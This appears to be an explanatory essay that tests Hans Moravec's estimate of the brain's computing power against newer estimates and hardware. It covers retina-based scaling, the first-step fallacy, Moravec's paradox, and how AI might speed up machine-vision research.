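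Moravec extended the trend in computer speed to get a date. A typical AI program in 1998 ran on a machine that did 500 million instructions per second, so computers had to become 200,000 times faster, or double in speed 17.6 times, to reach his target. By his account, computer power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would reach the target in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. He predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030.

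The hardware forecast has proved fairly accurate. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that can do about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second. It cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, the price Moravec had in mind for a machine's "brain". The card reaches that speed only when doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, but that is the kind of arithmetic neural networks need.

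More recent estimates for the brain are mostly higher. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He found 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible, and thought 10^15 more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

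Hardware in 2026 covers most of this range. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does about 10^15 operations per second at the precision AI developers commonly use, and a data centre with 100,000 of them does about 10^20. Yet a gaming computer that reaches Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second can't do everything a person can. Either matching the brain takes more computing power than he thought, or it also takes something besides computing power.

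### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's multiplication assumes that a cubic millimetre of retina does about as much computing as a cubic millimetre of any other part of the brain. He could have compared the two in other ways, and Carlsmith shows how much the choice matters:

| What the comparison uses | Brain relative to retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
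| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The range for mass is wide because published weights for the retina differ by a factor of 20, from 0.02 to 0.4 grams. Moravec himself used neuron counts in the 1980s and, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, got 10^13, a tenth of his later figure.

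The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), because the retina is a flat and highly specialized tissue. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so brains should maximize computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He agreed that the retina was not typical. It has to be thin and transparent, which might make it either more or less densely packed with computation than other tissue.

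According to *The vertebrate retina*, signals pass through the retina almost entirely in one direction, while most other parts of the brain have a great deal of feedback. The retina also probably changes less with experience. If learning and feedback need extra computing, Moravec's figure is too low.

The table's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but if computers double in speed every 18 months, that difference shifts the forecast date by only 15 years. Forecasts based on exponential growth can therefore be roughly right even if the target is far off, as long as the growth continues.

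### What the retina does

The calculation also assumes that detecting edges and movement is most of what the retina does. Moravec described five kinds of retinal neuron, but these are broad classes, and *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert et al., 2026) cites an estimate of around 130 types in most mammals. Primates have at least 20 types of ganglion cell alone. *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes* (Kling, Brackbill et al., 2025) notes that researchers still know little about what each type signals to the brain when an animal looks at a natural scene.

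The retina seems to make short-term predictions too. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (2026), Taylor, Zenke and colleagues trained simulated retinas on films of natural scenes. Some learned to reproduce the current frame, and others to predict a frame about an eighth of a second ahead. The predictive retinas better matched recordings from several species. They also responded when an expected stimulus failed to appear, as real retinas do, while the others did not.

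Neural networks that predict the output of real retinas need far more computing than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith estimates that two such networks use 10^7 and 10^8 operations per second for each ganglion cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. A whole retina would then need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, the higher of which equals Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. Scaling up from the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

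These figures are probably too high for a machine that only has to see. The networks predict when individual cells fire, which may not matter to the result, and their designers were not trying to minimize computation. An ordinary image classifier can process ten larger pictures a second with only about 10^10 operations.

Carlsmith uses a computer chip, the V100, to illustrate the danger of modelling every part. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10^19 per second. The chip does about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates based on synapses could be too high for a similar reason, or too low if synapses do complicated things that a simple count leaves out.

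### Was hardware the bottleneck?

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date for human-level machines only if the software is ready when the hardware is. Moravec argued that it would be, because a lack of computing power had held AI back. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their programs ran at about a million instructions per second throughout. Once the power available to them began to double every year, programs for reading text and recognizing speech started to work.

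The economist Robin Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because the work obviously needed fast computers. He said those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines would not necessarily fix. He also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, the field should fire most of its researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest.

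Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough computing power for human-level AI in 20 years, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", but his answer implies that hardware alone is not enough.

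The history of image recognition supports both men. Neural networks needed faster computers, but they also needed ImageNet's labelled photographs, which could not have come from faster hardware alone.

Deep learning has since blurred the distinction, because training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training takes much more computing than running the trained software. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, which won the ImageNet competition in 2015. It uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, and training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Moravec's date is for a computer that could run a human-level system, and creating one could take far more computing power.

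### The first-step fallacy

A more general weakness of the inference from a retina to a brain is that it treats a working model of the retina as a small fraction of the whole job and assumes that more of the same work will complete the rest. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it a central part of his criticism of AI. An early success is partial progress toward a goal only if the same approach can eventually reach that goal, and whether it can is in doubt here.

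In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. He said that calling early programs progress towards AI was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A monkey that improves may climb higher every year, but climbing will never get it out of the atmosphere.

Malik's "fallacy of the successful first step" is a narrower warning than Dreyfus's. It concerns a single vision problem, where the last percent of accuracy takes far longer than the first ninety. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle was always common sense. His objection would hold even if a machine performed its task perfectly, because the next task might need something entirely different.

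The best reply is that one method, deep learning, has worked on many tasks. Mitchell, who is sceptical of short timelines, credits it with the major advances of the previous decade in speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. Engineers used different designs and data for each task, but they trained a many-layered network in much the same way. Researchers didn't need a new theory of language to move from pictures to translation.

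Two of Mitchell's examples turned out very differently. Some commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and others called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a step towards general intelligence. Deep Blue relied on chips built to evaluate chess positions, which were no use for anything else. GPT-3's successors can write programs, answer questions about photographs and control robots. Both claims rested on the same weak reasoning, but the one about GPT-3 now looks largely right, which shows that a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion.

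The best evidence that a method could lead to general intelligence is that it has already worked on tasks unlike the one it started with. Deep learning has done this, though that doesn't prove it will work on every remaining task. Emulation of nervous tissue has a much weaker record, because researchers could model motion detection in the fly only after decades of work on what that circuit was for. A perfect artificial retina would help blind people, but engineers would learn very little from it about how to build a machine that can plan a journey or understand a joke.

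### Does seeing require general intelligence?

Another argument links vision directly to general intelligence. Karpathy's photograph of the prank makes sense only to a viewer who knows about scales, weight, embarrassment and what other people have noticed. Almost any fact about the world could be needed to interpret some picture. If so, full visual interpretation may be "AI-complete", meaning that nobody can solve it without solving the rest of AI too.

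This is partly right, since a machine with no knowledge of people could not interpret the hallway. But general intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out the broad range of mental tasks that people can do, which takes more than knowing a great deal about everyday life. A ten-year-old can get the joke without being able to learn contract law or plan the construction of a bridge. A machine could interpret scenes as well as that child and still fail at most adult work. Visual interpretation comes closest to general intelligence when the scene is new to the viewer, as with an unfamiliar sport, where the viewer has to work out the rules to follow the action.

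The opposite case, strong reasoning with unreliable sight, already exists. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on their exam with what AI achieved in mathematics in 2026. Their examples include verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On one exam question, several models failed to recognize that four of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them.

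The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a model needs only one successful attempt to prove a theorem, whereas everyday seeing requires it to be right consistently. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof in 500 attempts, and a proof-checking program can identify that proof. If a model miscounts objects 1% of the time, it has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 counts without a mistake, and no program can reliably identify the wrong counts.

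The two abilities are still partly linked. Newer general-purpose models are better at both, and the strongest now consistently pass most of the exam's vision questions. But longer reasoning, which greatly improves the same models' mathematics, does little for their counting, so a model's skill at one ability is a poor guide to its skill at the other.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

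He explained this by evolution. Animals have been competing to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so people inherit very good machinery for both, which works outside awareness. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. In a passage quoted in *On logic and generative AI* (2024), he concluded that abstract thought seems hard only because people have not yet become good at it. Malik described the same mistake of judging a task's difficulty by how much effort people notice.

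In his 1998 paper, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

Many researchers expected the opposite order. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed to recognize one's mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning, said that AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a person less than one second of thought. Mitchell cites both as underestimating what happens below awareness. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) reported that the psychologist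 Gary Marcus applied the range of 20 to 50 years to machines that could read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Machine reasoning has advanced faster than that range would suggest, although proving theorems is not the everyday fluency he had in mind.

The paradox is still only a rough guide, because it treats perception as a single skill. Machines matched a trained person at naming ImageNet's objects in 2015, but several models were still miscounting coffee mugs in 2026. The 2015 result fits Ng's rule, since a person can name an object in a moment. Counting the mugs or following a rope through a tangle takes a person many seconds, so failures on those tasks don't contradict the rule.

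The evolutionary explanation is also weaker than the observation. A long evolutionary history is reason to expect people to see very well, which makes the human standard high. But machines don't learn by evolving, so it doesn't follow that they must take a long time to reach it. Training may explain the order as much as evolution does. A program can check a model's proofs and give it feedback millions of times, but nobody has an automatic way to check what a stranger in a video intends.

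Because the two are separate, a predicted date for general intelligence sets neither an earliest nor a latest date for human-level vision. Engineers could build a reliable visual aid for blind people that could not run a business or learn a profession. A system could also outperform professionals at most office work in 2050 and still misjudge whether a child is about to step off a kerb.

### Using AI to improve machine vision

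A model with imperfect vision can still help researchers improve machine vision, because much of the work is writing code, running experiments and analysing errors, none of which requires good eyesight. Kelly and colleagues already used models for part of their study. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all 58,752 answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the 5,552 wrong ones by cause. At a minute per answer, the grading alone would have taken one person about six months of full-time work.

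How much sooner AI could bring human-level vision depends on how much of the research it can take over. Suppose human-level vision is 30 years away at the present pace, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. The other half still takes 15 years, so the total falls only to 16.5 years. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work by the same factor, the total falls to 5.7 years. Once AI is fast enough, the total depends more on how much work is left to humans than on further gains in speed.

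Ströh and colleagues ran into this limit when they mapped a mouse's retina. Deep learning did the initial tracing so well that a typical cell of the simplest kind needed two minutes of correction, while more complex cells needed about 40. The volume contains an estimated 100,000 cells. After a year, 111 people had corrected about a quarter of them, which was roughly 35% of the total work. At that rate, the rest would take nearly two more years.

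Gathering real-world evidence is likely to be the slow part of machine vision research. Researchers can't speed up the collection of a year's data on road crashes, or a trial in which blind people use a new device at home. Simulated scenes help because the program that draws a scene has an exact record of what is in it, so it can produce unlimited training pictures with correct answers. When models label real photographs instead, a new model trained on those labels can learn their mistakes.
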